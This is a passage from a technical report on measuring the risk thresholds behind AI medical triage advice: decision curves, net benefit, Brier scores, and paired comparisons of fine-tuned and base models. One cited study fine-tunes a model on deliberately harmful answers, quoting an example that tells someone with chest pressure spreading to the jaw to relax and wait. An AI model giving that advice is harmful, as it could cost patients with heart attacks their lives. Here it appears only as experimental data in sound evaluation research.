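### Why yes-or-no advice has a useful range

Someone who follows yes-or-no advice learns only whether the model flagged a patient ("act") or cleared them ("wait"). The best estimate of a flagged patient's risk is therefore the share of flagged patients who have the condition. If that share is above t, acting on the flagged patients is better than acting on no one. If the share of cleared patients who have the condition is below t, leaving them alone is better than acting on everyone. Following the advice is therefore better than either policy when t lies between the two shares.

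The formula gives the same answer. Net benefit is above zero when

cases caught > needless actions × t/(1 − t)

which rearranges to

cases caught / (cases caught + needless actions) > t

Switching from acting on everyone to following the model loses the missed cases and avoids an action for everyone the model rightly cleared. The switch pays when

missed cases / (missed cases + people rightly cleared) < t

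*Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None* (Hoessly, 2026) derives both conditions for models that output probabilities, where they have to be checked at each threshold. With yes-or-no advice, the two shares are fixed, so the same pair of numbers applies at every threshold. If the advice is unrelated to the risk, the two shares are equal and the useful range is empty.

### The ChatGPT Health figures

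ChatGPT Health caught 31 of the 64 emergencies in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Yamin and colleagues put its false-alarm rate in 512 other cases at about 10%, or roughly 51 false alarms.

| Advice | Emergency | No emergency | Share with an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital now | 31 | 51 | 37.8% |
| Anything less urgent | 33 | 461 | 6.7% |

The service's advice is therefore useful for thresholds between 6.7% and 37.8%, which are cost ratios from about 14 down to 1.6. Net benefit at three cost ratios shows what happens inside and outside that range:

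| Cost ratio | Threshold | Follow the service | Send everyone | Send no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.035 | −0.778 | 0 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 0.036 | −0.067 | 0 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 0.049 | 0.067 | 0 |

At a ratio of 5, following the service is the best of the three options. Its advantage over sending everyone is equivalent to avoiding 51 needless visits per 100 patients without missing any more emergencies. At a ratio of 20, the 33 missed emergencies outweigh the visits saved, and sending everyone would be better. The service's net benefit is higher at 20 than at 5 only because needless visits count for less, so net benefits are comparable only within a row.

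Other models comfortably beat a policy of sending everyone to hospital. Even a model with the worst figures that Yamin and colleagues found among them (94% of emergencies caught, 28% false alarms) would be useful at risk thresholds from about 1.0% to 29.6%, and its net benefit at a ratio of 20 would be 0.092.

### The mix of cases in the test set

One in nine cases in this test was an emergency, but the share is probably much lower among people who message a health assistant. Suppose it is 2%, and the service still catches 48% of emergencies and sends 10% of everyone else to hospital. Among 10,000 people, it would catch 97 of 200 emergencies and send in 976 others. Of the people it flagged, 9.0% would have an emergency, as would 1.2% of those it cleared. The useful range of risk thresholds would therefore run from 1.2% to 9.0%, or cost ratios from about 86 down to 10.

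Both conclusions in the table would then reverse. At a ratio of 5, following the service would have a net benefit of −0.010, so sending no one would be better. At a ratio of 20, the service would have a net benefit of 0.005 and would do better than both simple policies. Which people benefit from the model's advice therefore depends on how common emergencies are.

The highest useful cost ratio is about 8.5 times the lowest in both populations, because a change in prevalence multiplies both ends of the range by the same amount. This figure of 8.5 is the diagnostic odds ratio. A tester can therefore report it from the test set and use local data on prevalence to work out where the range lies.

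The useful range also depends on the kind of emergency. If the service had missed every kind as often as it missed asthma (28 of 32), the useful range in the test set would have shrunk to between 10.8% and 13.6%. If it had missed every kind as often as it missed diabetic ketoacidosis (5 of 32), the range would have widened to between 2.1% and 51%.

Researchers who study rare diseases have the same problem when they recruit extra patients with the disease. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, adapted decision curves to such samples, and *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* makes the case for reweighting. For yes-or-no advice, the tester can put the local prevalence into a version of the formula that uses rates:

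net benefit = prevalence × share of emergencies caught − (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate × t/(1 − t)

This corrects the number of emergencies but not how hard they are to recognise. If the harmless cases in real life are milder than the ones in the test, the false-alarm rate will differ too. It is better to draw the test cases from real demand. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes how to do this using records of patients' first contact with Germany's medical on-call service.

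### Comparing several advisers

Decision curves can also compare advisers with each other. One adviser catches more cases than another but also causes more needless actions, and the two are equally good when the extra cases caught equal the extra needless actions times t/(1 − t). The *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* compared rules that English ambulance services could use to identify badly injured patients. Four of them offered the best trade-offs:

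| Triage tool | Cases caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trauma score | 10% | 1% |
| MATTS specific | 37% | 5% |
| MATTS balanced | 58% | 13% |
| MATTS sensitive | 72% | 24% |

The "specific" tool was the best choice for anyone who would accept between 6 and 16 false alarms per case caught. The rates in the table reproduce those limits if about 2.4% of the patients had major injuries. At that prevalence, the balanced tool would be best from 16 to about 32 false alarms per case caught, and the sensitive tool above that. A tool that misses 63% of serious injuries can be the right choice for a service with few trauma beds, which is hard to see from the rates alone.

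### Working back to a threshold

The range of thresholds at which a model's advice is useful is much wider than the range in which the model's own threshold must lie. In this report's first worked example, the model sent 160 of 1,000 people to hospital. Emergencies occurred in 44% of the people it flagged and 3.6% of those it cleared, so its advice is useful at thresholds from 3.6% to 44%. But its advice switched between a group with a 10% risk and a group with a 30% risk, so its own threshold lies between those two values. The useful range is wider because each end is the average risk of everyone on one side of the switch, including people whose risk is far from the threshold.

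Beating two crude policies is also an easy standard to meet. For someone with a threshold of 5%, that model beats both, yet sending the 10% group as well would be better. A stricter standard is the best policy available from the model's own probabilities. For each t, the tester tries every cut-off on the stated probabilities and keeps the one with the highest net benefit. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, call the resulting line the upper envelope and use it to show how much a model would gain from better calibration alone.

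The tester can also use the same line to estimate a threshold. The tester subtracts the net benefit of the model's actual decisions from the upper envelope at each t, then finds the t where the difference is smallest. For the model in the first example, the difference is zero between 10% and 30%, the range in which its advice switches.

Real models are less tidy. Suppose a second assistant states the same probabilities for the same 1,000 people but follows them loosely:

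| Stated probability | People | Emergencies | Sent to hospital | Emergencies among those sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 600 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 240 | 24 | 40 | 4 |
| 15% | 100 | 30 | 60 | 18 |
| 40% | 60 | 40 | 54 | 36 |

It sends 154 people to hospital, 58 of whom have an emergency. These are its losses per 1,000 people:

| Threshold | Best net benefit available | Actual net benefit | Loss | Loss if the two costs add up to 1 |
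|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77.9 | 52.9 | 24.9 | 23.7 |
| 10% | 60.0 | 47.3 | 12.7 | 11.4 |
| 20% | 47.5 | 34.0 | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| 30% | 31.4 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 10.2 |
| 40% | 26.7 | −6.0 | 32.7 | 19.6 |

Measured in net benefit, the loss is smallest at a threshold of 10%, where a missed case counts as 9 times as bad as a false positive. In the last column, the loss is smallest at 30%, where the ratio is 2.3. Both columns score the same decisions, but in different units. Net benefit gives a missed case a weight of 1 at every threshold. The last column makes the weights of the two errors add up to 1, so a missed case has a weight of 1 − t, which shrinks the losses at high thresholds. The choice of units doesn't matter at a single threshold, but it matters here because this method compares losses across thresholds. The loss barely changes between 10% and 30%, so it is sensible to report that range.

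*Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) describes the same problem for methods that infer a decision-maker's goals by minimising a loss. Different loss functions give different estimates, and the standard approach doesn't measure uncertainty. A tester can estimate it by resampling whole cases at random and repeating the calculation.

The cases also need to include some close calls. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies how to infer how much weight someone gives to false positives from their yes-or-no decisions, and finds that this is easier when the decisions are uncertain.

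A cost ratio fitted to stated probabilities and decisions, as in the previous section, is a different quantity from the least-loss ratio. For this assistant, fitting a logistic curve on the log odds of the stated probability gives a threshold of about 12% and a ratio of 7.6. This fit doesn't use the column of emergencies. The least-loss method uses that column and weights each departure from the best policy by the harm it causes. Doubling all the assistant's stated probabilities would change the fitted threshold but not the least-loss one, which depends only on how the probabilities rank the patients.

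The fitted ratio better describes how the model weighs errors given its own estimates, while the least-loss threshold identifies the people whose preferences the advice serves best. If the advice draws on information missing from the model's stated probabilities, it can have a higher net benefit than the upper envelope, which makes the loss negative.

### Choosing the range of reasonable thresholds

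The operator has to decide which thresholds matter before anyone looks at a decision curve. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to testing models on new patients, recommends discussing this with clinical experts and patient focus groups. It also warns that one threshold is unlikely to suit every setting and person, so the operator will usually need to choose a range.

Few people can name a probability, but most can answer the question "How many people like this would you send to hospital to find one emergency?" An answer of 10 means a threshold of 10%. It also means that missing an emergency is considered nine times as bad as a needless visit, because nine of the ten visits are needless. The tester should check that the answer includes the person with the emergency. An answer of 2 means a threshold of 50% if that person is included and 33% if not.

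Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, describe how to find the ends of the range of thresholds. A threshold is too low if the harms of acting at that risk outweigh any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would want that much certainty before acting. In their example of prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues set the upper end at 20%. They consider a threshold of 2% or 3% hard to justify for this procedure, because it is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy.

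Trial results can provide a check on the threshold a panel gives. Suppose a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. It does more good than harm only for patients whose risk is above 10%, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. A panel whose answers are far from the calculated threshold may be weighing something the trial didn't measure, or may have misunderstood the question.

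Clinicians and patients may give different answers, and averaging them would hide the disagreement, so it is better to keep a range that covers both. Suppose a hospital's range is 5% to 15%. ChatGPT Health is useful only above 6.7% in the test set and only below 9.0% at a prevalence of 2%, so it doesn't cover the hospital's range in either population. Vickers and colleagues would call the benefit of such a model unproven, or limited to settings with a narrower range of preferences. They also warn against the common mistake of adopting thresholds because a model does well at them. An operator who did that would be judging how bad a missed emergency is by where the model performs well.

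### The dispute over decision curves and Brier scores

Many researchers judge probabilities with the Brier score instead. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) objects to this practice. The Brier score is proportional to the average harm from a model's errors over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, weighted equally. Half of that weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a needless visit is treated as worse than a missed emergency. For a hospital interested in thresholds from 5% to 15%, only a tenth of the weight is relevant.

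A recent triage test supports the objection. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou et al., 2026) evaluates Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options. Among five models, Jev had the best Brier score but came fourth at choosing the right action. The paper also compares two ways of getting Jev to recognise when a patient hasn't given enough information, which was the case at 37 of 135 points in the test conversations.

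| How Jev was asked | Gaps recognised at a 50% cut-off | Needless requests | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask for more" as one of four options | 1 of 37 | 1 of 98 | 0.203 |
| Separate yes-or-no question | 36 of 37 | 54 of 98 | 0.212 |

The difference between the Brier scores could easily be due to chance. But if failing to ask is five times as bad as asking needlessly, the separate question has a net benefit of 0.187, compared with 0.006 for the other method. Part of that difference comes from the 50% cut-off, which doesn't suit a ratio of 5. When You and colleagues used other cases to pick cut-offs that limited needless requests, the separate question still did better. It recognised 26 gaps with 15 needless requests, while the other method recognised 17 with 16.

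Flores and colleagues accept the objection but think Brier scores can still be useful in the clinic if they are averaged over only the reasonable range of thresholds. To do this for 5% to 15%, the tester raises every stated probability below 5% to 5%, lowers every one above 15% to 15%, and computes the Brier score. The tester then subtracts the score that perfect predictions would get after the same treatment and divides the difference by the width of the range. A patient with a stated risk of 40% counts the same as one with 15%, as they should, because both would go to hospital at every threshold in the range.

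One test of this method used models that predict breast cancer, where experts disagree about whether to offer a preventive drug at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One model, tuned for a 2% threshold, had by far the worst ordinary Brier score (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the other three) but the best Brier score over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%.

Flores and colleagues object to the alternative of averaging net benefit over the range, because net benefit gives every case caught the same value at every threshold. Men considering prostate treatment, for example, may value survival equally but differ in how much they mind the side effects, which also reduce the value of treating a man who does have cancer.

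Millard and colleagues reach a more balanced conclusion after comparing decision curves with cost curves, an older tool from computer science that plots the expected cost of a model's errors against the relative cost of false positives and false negatives. Cost curves are usually drawn using the best possible cut-off at each point, which is optimistic. A version called the Brier curve uses the model's probabilities as they stand, and the area under it is the Brier score. At any one threshold, decision curves and Brier curves rank models the same way. The rankings can differ only when someone combines thresholds, because the two costs add up to a constant in the Brier curve but not in the decision curve.

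Neither assumption holds in general. For an older man, a missed prostate cancer takes away fewer years of life and a biopsy carries more risk, so both harms change with age, and not necessarily by matching amounts. Millard and colleagues therefore recommend working out the harms for the specific case before combining thresholds. An operator can often avoid the problem by comparing the models at each threshold in the agreed range, and needs an average only if the models' curves cross within that range.

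Researchers also disagree about how much error margins matter. Vickers and colleagues argue that they matter little for the choice itself, just as someone hurrying home should take the bus route with the shorter average time even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Hoessly recommends showing them because an observed net benefit varies from sample to sample, and *Decision curve analysis*, a later paper, covers intervals and significance tests. The bus argument is sound for someone who has to leave now, but a hospital can usually postpone a launch and test more cases. For ChatGPT Health, more cases could easily change the answer, because its 64 emergency responses came from only four vignettes.

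## Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model

Every method described so far measures one model at a time. A tester can establish that a medical assistant starts sending patients to hospital when their risk reaches 25%, but not whether that threshold came from fine-tuning or was already in the base model. To find out, the tester runs the same measurements on the base model.

Comparing the two models shows how tuning changed the threshold, but not whether the new threshold is right. Suppose the base model's threshold is 12% and the tuned model's is 25%. A hospital with a cost ratio of 3 needs a threshold of 25%, so tuning corrected a model that sent in too many people. If the hospital's cost ratio is 9, the right threshold is 10%, and the base model was closer to it. An operator can judge whether the threshold is right from the tuned model alone, but the developer needs the comparison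 to work out which training data to change.

### The paired design

The fine-tuned model must be compared with the exact model it was tuned from, because closely related models can behave differently. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 44 open models whether using a tool was wise in a given situation, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room. Of two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small, one approved the tool less often than the evidence justified, and the other approved it more often than justified. A tester who compared a tuned version of one release with the other release would mistake this difference for an effect of tuning.

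Both models should get the same cases, wordings, system prompts, length limits and sampling settings. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found, in 168,000 trials on three models, that sampling temperature affected both the models' discrimination and their bias towards confident or cautious answers. A difference in temperature could therefore be mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

Many medical models start from an instruction-tuned model, which responds to questions with answers, as the fine-tuned model does. A purely pretrained model only continues text, so it may follow a patient's message with a second patient's message instead of advice. One workaround is to rewrite each case as a document that stops at "The nurse told her to", then compare the probabilities of two fixed endings, "go to hospital tonight" and "wait until morning". Both models must be tested in this format, and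 the fine-tuned model's ordinary prose answers need a separate run.

Worked examples in the prompt can teach a pretrained model the format, but they may also teach it a threshold. Using equal numbers of "act" and "wait" examples, all with risks near 0% or 100%, makes that less likely. If the base model still gives no usable answer in some cases, the tester can calculate its threshold twice, counting those cases once as "act" and once as "wait".

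Even a pretrained model that answers every case may have no stable threshold. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) had language models choose between pairs of gambles and fitted several economic models to the choices. The best fit predicted 70% of the choices made by the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and 94% of those made by its instruction-tuned version. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 75% and 83%. A tester should therefore check the base model's curve for the problems described earlier, such as a flat slope, before subtracting one threshold from the other.

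Because both models answer the same cases, the tester can compare them case by case. For yes-or-no advice, the usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores every case where the models agree. If tuning had no effect, the remaining cases should split about evenly between changes from "act" to "wait" and changes the other way. With 25 such cases, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5, in either direction, would happen by chance about 0.4% of the time.

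For a ladder, the tester fits a curve to each model and bootstraps the difference between their thresholds, using the same wordings for both models in each resample. A wording that raises one model's threshold will often raise the other's, and this shared effect cancels out in the difference. If the wording effects in the two models have a correlation of 0.75, pairing halves the part of the interval's width that comes from wording.

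### Training seeds and placebo fine-tunes

Fine-tuning involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples. A random seed fixes these choices, and a different seed gives a slightly different model. Testing one tuned model is enough to describe the assistant that a hospital deploys, but a claim about the effect of the training data requires several models, each tuned on the same data with a different seed.

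The comparison also needs a placebo fine-tune, a second model tuned the same way on data that should not move the threshold. Any tuning can change a model's style, the length of its answers or how often it adds warnings, and these changes can affect its advice. The placebo should match the medical fine-tune in number of examples, example length and training settings.

Suppose a base model has a threshold of 12%, and a developer tunes it three times on medical advice and three times on questions about travel and cooking. These are the invented thresholds, averaged on the log-odds scale:

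| Tuning data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 22% | 25% | 29% | 25.2% |
| Travel and cooking (placebo) | 13% | 14% | 16% | 14.3% |

The estimated odds at the threshold were 2.5 times the base model's after medical tuning and 1.2 times after placebo tuning, so the medical data account for a factor of about 2.0 (95% interval 1.4 to 2.9). With one seed for each kind of data, the estimate could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 2.7.

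A developer can also train a model with and without the data of interest, keeping the rest of the training set fixed, and compare the results. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this with models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled news texts improved the judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed those of chat messages, so that the model tended to pick the wrong answer. Training on correct labels for one kind of case can therefore worsen a model's answers on another, so a hospital that tunes a model on chest pain should also test it on other complaints.

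### Splitting a fall in referrals into three parts

A tuned model may send fewer people to hospital because it ranks patients differently (discrimination), because it states different probabilities for the same risks (calibration), or because it requires a higher stated probability before it recommends action (the threshold). In this invented example, both models assessed the same 1,000 people, 100 of whom had an emergency:

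| Model | Stated probability | People | Emergencies | Observed frequency | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 600 | 6 | 1% | wait |
| Base | 5% | 200 | 10 | 5% | wait |
| Base | 20% | 120 | 24 | 20% | hospital |
| Base | 75% | 80 | 60 | 75% | hospital |
| Tuned | 1% | 600 | 12 | 2% | wait |
| Tuned | 2% | 220 | 11 | 5% | wait |
| Tuned | 8% | 60 | 12 | 20% | wait |
| Tuned | 15% | 50 | 15 | 30% | wait |
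| Tuned | 45% | 70 | 50 | 71% | hospital |

The base model is perfectly calibrated, while the tuned model understates every risk above 1% by a third or more, and usually by about half. Suppose further cases put the base model's threshold at a stated probability of 10% and the tuned model's at 25%. The tester can then get from one model's referrals to the other's by changing one thing at a time:

| Who goes to hospital | People | Emergencies caught |
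|---|---|---|
| Base model's advice | 200 | 84 |
| Everyone in a tuned-model group with an observed frequency above 10% | 180 | 77 |
| Everyone to whom the tuned model gives a stated probability above 10% | 120 | 65 |
| Tuned model's advice | 70 | 50 |

The first drop, of 20 people, comes from poorer discrimination: the tuned model has an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for the base model, so fewer patients end up in a group whose risk is clearly high. The next 60 people have a high enough risk, but the tuned model's stated probability for them is only 8%. The last 50 have a stated probability of 15%, which meets the base model's threshold but not the tuned model's.

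These shares depend on which change is applied first. If the tester first applied the 25% threshold to the base model's probabilities, only 80 people would go to hospital, so the threshold would seem to explain 120 of the 130 lost referrals. The tester should therefore report each model's AUROC, calibration and threshold, and use the shares only as an illustration.

Changes in calibration and threshold are easier to separate on the odds scale, where the order of separating them doesn't matter. This method also works without outcome data. The tester measures each model's threshold twice, once on a ladder of cases with known probabilities and once from the model's stated probabilities and decisions. Suppose the fine-tuned model's threshold on the ladder is 47%, compared with 10% for the base model, which multiplies the odds by 8. On the stated scale, the threshold rises from 10% to 25%, which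 multiplies the odds by 3. The remaining factor of 8/3, about 2.7, is the change in calibration. A loss of discrimination would show up separately, as a flatter curve on the ladder.

### When calibration alone explains the fall

Now suppose tuning leaves the ranking of patients and the 10% threshold unchanged but divides the odds behind every stated probability by three:

| People | Emergencies | Base: stated probability | Base: advice | Tuned: stated probability | Tuned: advice |
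|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 6 | 1% | wait | 0.3% | wait |
| 200 | 10 | 5% | wait | 1.7% | wait |
| 120 | 24 | 20% | hospital | 7.7% | wait |
| 80 | 60 | 75% | hospital | 50% | hospital |

After tuning, referrals fall from 200 to 80, and emergencies caught fall from 84 to 60. The threshold measured on a ladder would rise from 10% to 25%, and the implied cost ratio would fall from 9 to 3. Yet the tuned model still refers patients once its stated probability of an emergency reaches 10%, so the relative weight it gives a missed emergency and a needless visit has not changed. The ladder threshold could rise in this way if the tuning data contained three times as many harmless cases per emergency as the hospital's caseload.

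The remedy is to correct the probabilities, either by multiplying the stated odds by three or by applying a 3.6% cut-off outside the model. Telling the model to give more weight to missed emergencies might also restore the referrals, but only by adding a second error that cancels out the first. The model would then refer too many people whenever a doctor or risk calculator gave it an accurate probability.

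The tester can check whether only calibration has changed by stating the risk in the prompt. If so, both models should send in a patient whose stated risk is 20%. The check isn't perfect, because tuning can also change how a model uses a probability it is given. When Laubrock stated different base rates in the prompt, the pretrained models adjusted their answers too little and most of the post-trained ones adjusted them too much. Giving both models several probabilities would reveal a difference like this.

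### Tuning on deliberately bad medical advice

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, used much of this design on medical advice. They took an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters and fine-tuned it on harmful answers. One training example described shortness of breath and chest pressure spreading to the jaw, and the answer recommended relaxing and waiting a few more days. As a placebo, they fine-tuned the original model on correct medical advice with the same settings. They gave all three models 93 prompts describing urgent situations and searched the answers for phrases recommending urgent care.

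| Model | Recommended urgent care | Change from the base model (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.0% | |
| Tuned on bad advice | 10.8% | −18.3 points (−29.0 to −8.6) |
| Tuned on correct advice | 36.6% | +7.5 points (−4.3 to 18.3) |

The fall after bad advice is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0015 on McNemar's test, after correction for multiple comparisons). Three training seeds gave rates between 8.6% and 10.8%, so the result doesn't depend on a single training run. The placebo's change was not significant, but this is weak evidence that correct advice has no effect, because the interval includes a rise of 18 points. The direct comparison between the two tuned models is more informative, with a rate 25.8 points lower after bad advice than after correct advice (14.0 to 37.6).

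Correct medical advice is a good placebo for some questions but not others. Comparing against a model tuned on it shows that the quality of the advice mattered, not just the medical subject matter. But a hospital that wants to know what ordinary medical tuning does would test the model tuned on correct advice, and would need a placebo from another field.

Ciaperoni and colleagues used such a placebo in an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B. Tuning on bad medical advice cut the urgent-care rate from 46.2% to 2.2%, while tuning on creative writing left it at 48.4%. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to every prompt significantly raised the rate for the base model but not for either tuned model, and the effect on the two tuned models differed by only 3.2 points (95% interval from −12.9 to 7.5). The results therefore don't show that bad medical advice in particular made the model ignore signs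 of urgency, although a comparison with the base model alone would have suggested it.

### Why the rate on urgent cases doesn't identify a threshold

A fall from 29.0% to 10.8% on urgent prompts could reflect a higher threshold, but it could also mean that the model has become worse at recognising emergencies. Telling these apart requires the rate on prompts that aren't urgent. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements, combines the two rates into a measure of discrimination:

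d′ = z(share of urgent cases sent) − z(share of other cases sent)

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.64. A d′ of zero means that the model can't tell urgent cases from others. The rates for other prompts in this table are invented:

| Model | Urgent prompts | Other prompts | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 29.0% | 5% | 1.1 |
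| Tuned, if it also sends fewer of the others | 10.8% | 1% | 1.1 |
| Tuned, if it sends as many of the others as before | 10.8% | 5% | 0.4 |
| Tuned, if it sends more of the others | 10.8% | 10.8% | 0 |

In the second row, discrimination hasn't changed, so the fall must come from the threshold or from calibration. In the last row, the advice has become useless, so a lower threshold would send more people to hospital at random. The full test set had 150 medical prompts, and the missing rate could have been calculated from the 57 that weren't urgent.

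The formula for d′ assumes that the strength of the evidence varies as much among urgent cases as among the others. Cacioli tested the equivalent assumption for factual questions by measuring a slope that equals 1 when the two spreads are the same. The slope was 0.77 to 0.87 for the base model and 0.52 to 0.63 for the instruction-tuned ones. When the slope is below 1, a change of threshold alone can look like a change in discrimination. Suppose a model with a slope of 0.6 flags 51% of urgent cases and 5% of others as urgent. A lower threshold could move it along the same ROC curve to 69% and 20%, and d′ would fall from 1.7 to 1.3. Comparing AUROCs avoids this problem.

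Even with both rates, the tester would know only that the model had become more reluctant to act on that set of prompts. Dong and colleagues point out that a cut-off estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. They instead used graded evidence, as a ladder does, and took the slope of each model's curve as its discrimination and the 50% point as its criterion. The criterion includes everything that makes a model more or less ready to act, even a preference for one answer word. When they reversed the question so that "no" meant "act", they found that the apparent reluctance of 4 of the 16 models they tested was mostly a preference for "no". A tester who uses yes-or-no questions should reverse them for both the base and the tuned model.

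Dong and colleagues also showed that training can move the criterion with no significant change in discrimination. They made four models more likely to act by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, then trained each original model to imitate its altered copy. Training on the correct answers moved the criterion and also improved discrimination. Ordinary medical tuning is closer to training on correct answers, so a tester should expect it to change both.

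### What comparisons of medical models have measured

No published study appears to have recovered a cost ratio for both a medical or legal model and its base model. Yamin and colleagues came closest by comparing ChatGPT Health with GPT-5-mini, but ChatGPT Health's configuration isn't public. The comparison of MedGemma with Gemma 3 covered only discrimination. Two other studies of medical models offer indirect evidence.

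*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a medically tuned variant. Each model classified whether a word in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson was unlikely to understand. Their answers differed on 565 of 2,990 items, and UltraMedical chose "jargon" in 563 of those. It was right in 196 of the 563, and its errors included labelling words such as "tablet" as jargon.

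A shift this one-sided suggests that the boundary between "jargon" and "not jargon" has moved. UltraMedical was also more overconfident, so its calibration had changed too. But differences in the training procedure could explain part of the result, and Keng and Sun tried to train their own controlled variant but didn't get a reliable model. The task also doesn't involve any harm to a patient, so the moved boundary isn't evidence about missed emergencies.

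Doshi (2026), in *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, looked at actual advice. Three medical models and three general ones answered 200 real patient questions, and three language models acted as judges. They scored six kinds of risky language from 0 (no potential for harm) to 5 (life-threatening if the patient acts on it). The overall scores were almost the same, with averages between 1.24 and 1.43 for all six models. The differences appeared in particular categories:

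| Kind of language | BioMistral minus Mistral | OpenBioLLM minus Phi-3.5-mini | Med42 minus Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency of care | −0.155* | +0.028 | −0.020 |
| Overconfident claims | +0.195* | +0.255* | −0.093 |
| Doses | −0.083 | −0.169* | −0.125* |
| High-risk medicines | −0.154* | −0.086* | +0.020 |

An asterisk marks a difference that remained significant after correction for all 18 tests. The urgency category covers both "go to the emergency room" and "this can wait", and false reassurance about serious symptoms gets the highest scores. BioMistral's lower urgency score could therefore mean that it recommended emergency care less often, as it would if medical tuning had raised its threshold for sending people to hospital, or that it gave dangerous reassurance less often. To tell which happened, someone would have to code the answers again, separating the two kinds of advice.

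The rise in overconfident claims may be a sign of poor calibration, although the judges often disagreed about which claims were overconfident. Their agreement was 0.31 for overconfidence and 0.66 for urgency, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Doshi suggests that medical papers teach models a more confident style. That would fit BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, which both had extra pretraining on biomedical text, while Med42 had only clinical instruction tuning.

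The pairs also limit what the study can show about fine-tuning. OpenBioLLM is an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, while Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and a different architecture, so any difference between them could have existed before the medical training. Med42 has the same architecture as its partner but was built on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Doshi included no placebo fine-tunes, which could have shown whether the changes came from medical data or from further training in general.

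### How post-training moves risk attitudes in general

There is more evidence on general-purpose models and financial risk. Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining, mainly instruction tuning and training on preferences. In an early study of post-training, *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) tuned Mistral 7B on examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. The base model's answers mostly described it as neutral towards risk. After tuning on all three kinds of examples, 98% of the answers described the model as risk-averse, and it invested less of an imaginary sum. Instructions to take more risk didn't easily reverse the change.

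Later results suggest that this shift isn't typical in size. Wang and colleagues gave models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, in which a higher score means more willingness to take risks. The instruction-tuned models were slightly more cautious than their pretrained versions but stayed in the test's "average" band. The prompt made a much bigger difference:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt urging caution | Prompt urging risk |
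|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |

Instruction tuning lowered Llama's score under the neutral prompt by only 2 points, but it widened the gap between the cautious and risk-taking prompts from 10 points to 27. If medical models behave similarly, a base model and its tuned version could have the same threshold under a neutral prompt but very different thresholds under a hospital's system prompt. This is another reason to test both models with the operator's own prompt.

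Developers can also fine-tune a model towards a chosen attitude to risk, as Buchanan and Foster report. Wang and colleagues tested how well this works. They generated the choices between gambles that a target attitude would produce, then trained models on them with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. The tuned models made the choice that fitted the target attitude in 85% to 98% of new gambles. But on a questionnaire about risks in daily life, their answers changed mainly on the financial questions and much less on health and safety. A test with gambles is therefore a poor substitute for a medical ladder. Even the direction of the change could differ, since an adviser who fears losses might send a patient to hospital for fear of a clot or keep the patient at home for fear of the bill.

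The same training can also affect base models differently. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained four models towards a fixed degree of caution, at which a sure $40 is better than a coin flip for $100 but a 75% chance of $600 is better than a sure $5. Two Gemma models adopted this attitude to risk much more fully than two Qwen models. The larger Gemma became too cautious on every test gamble close to the intended indifference point. All four models also became more inclined to favour short-term rewards, which wasn't a goal of the training.

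The amount of training also mattered. The Gemma models barely changed over the first few million tokens of training text and then changed sharply, while the Qwen models improved early and levelled off. A developer who measures a medical model's threshold halfway through tuning can't assume that the finished model will have the same threshold, or that the same data will affect a later base model in the same way.

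## Checking that the estimate can be trusted

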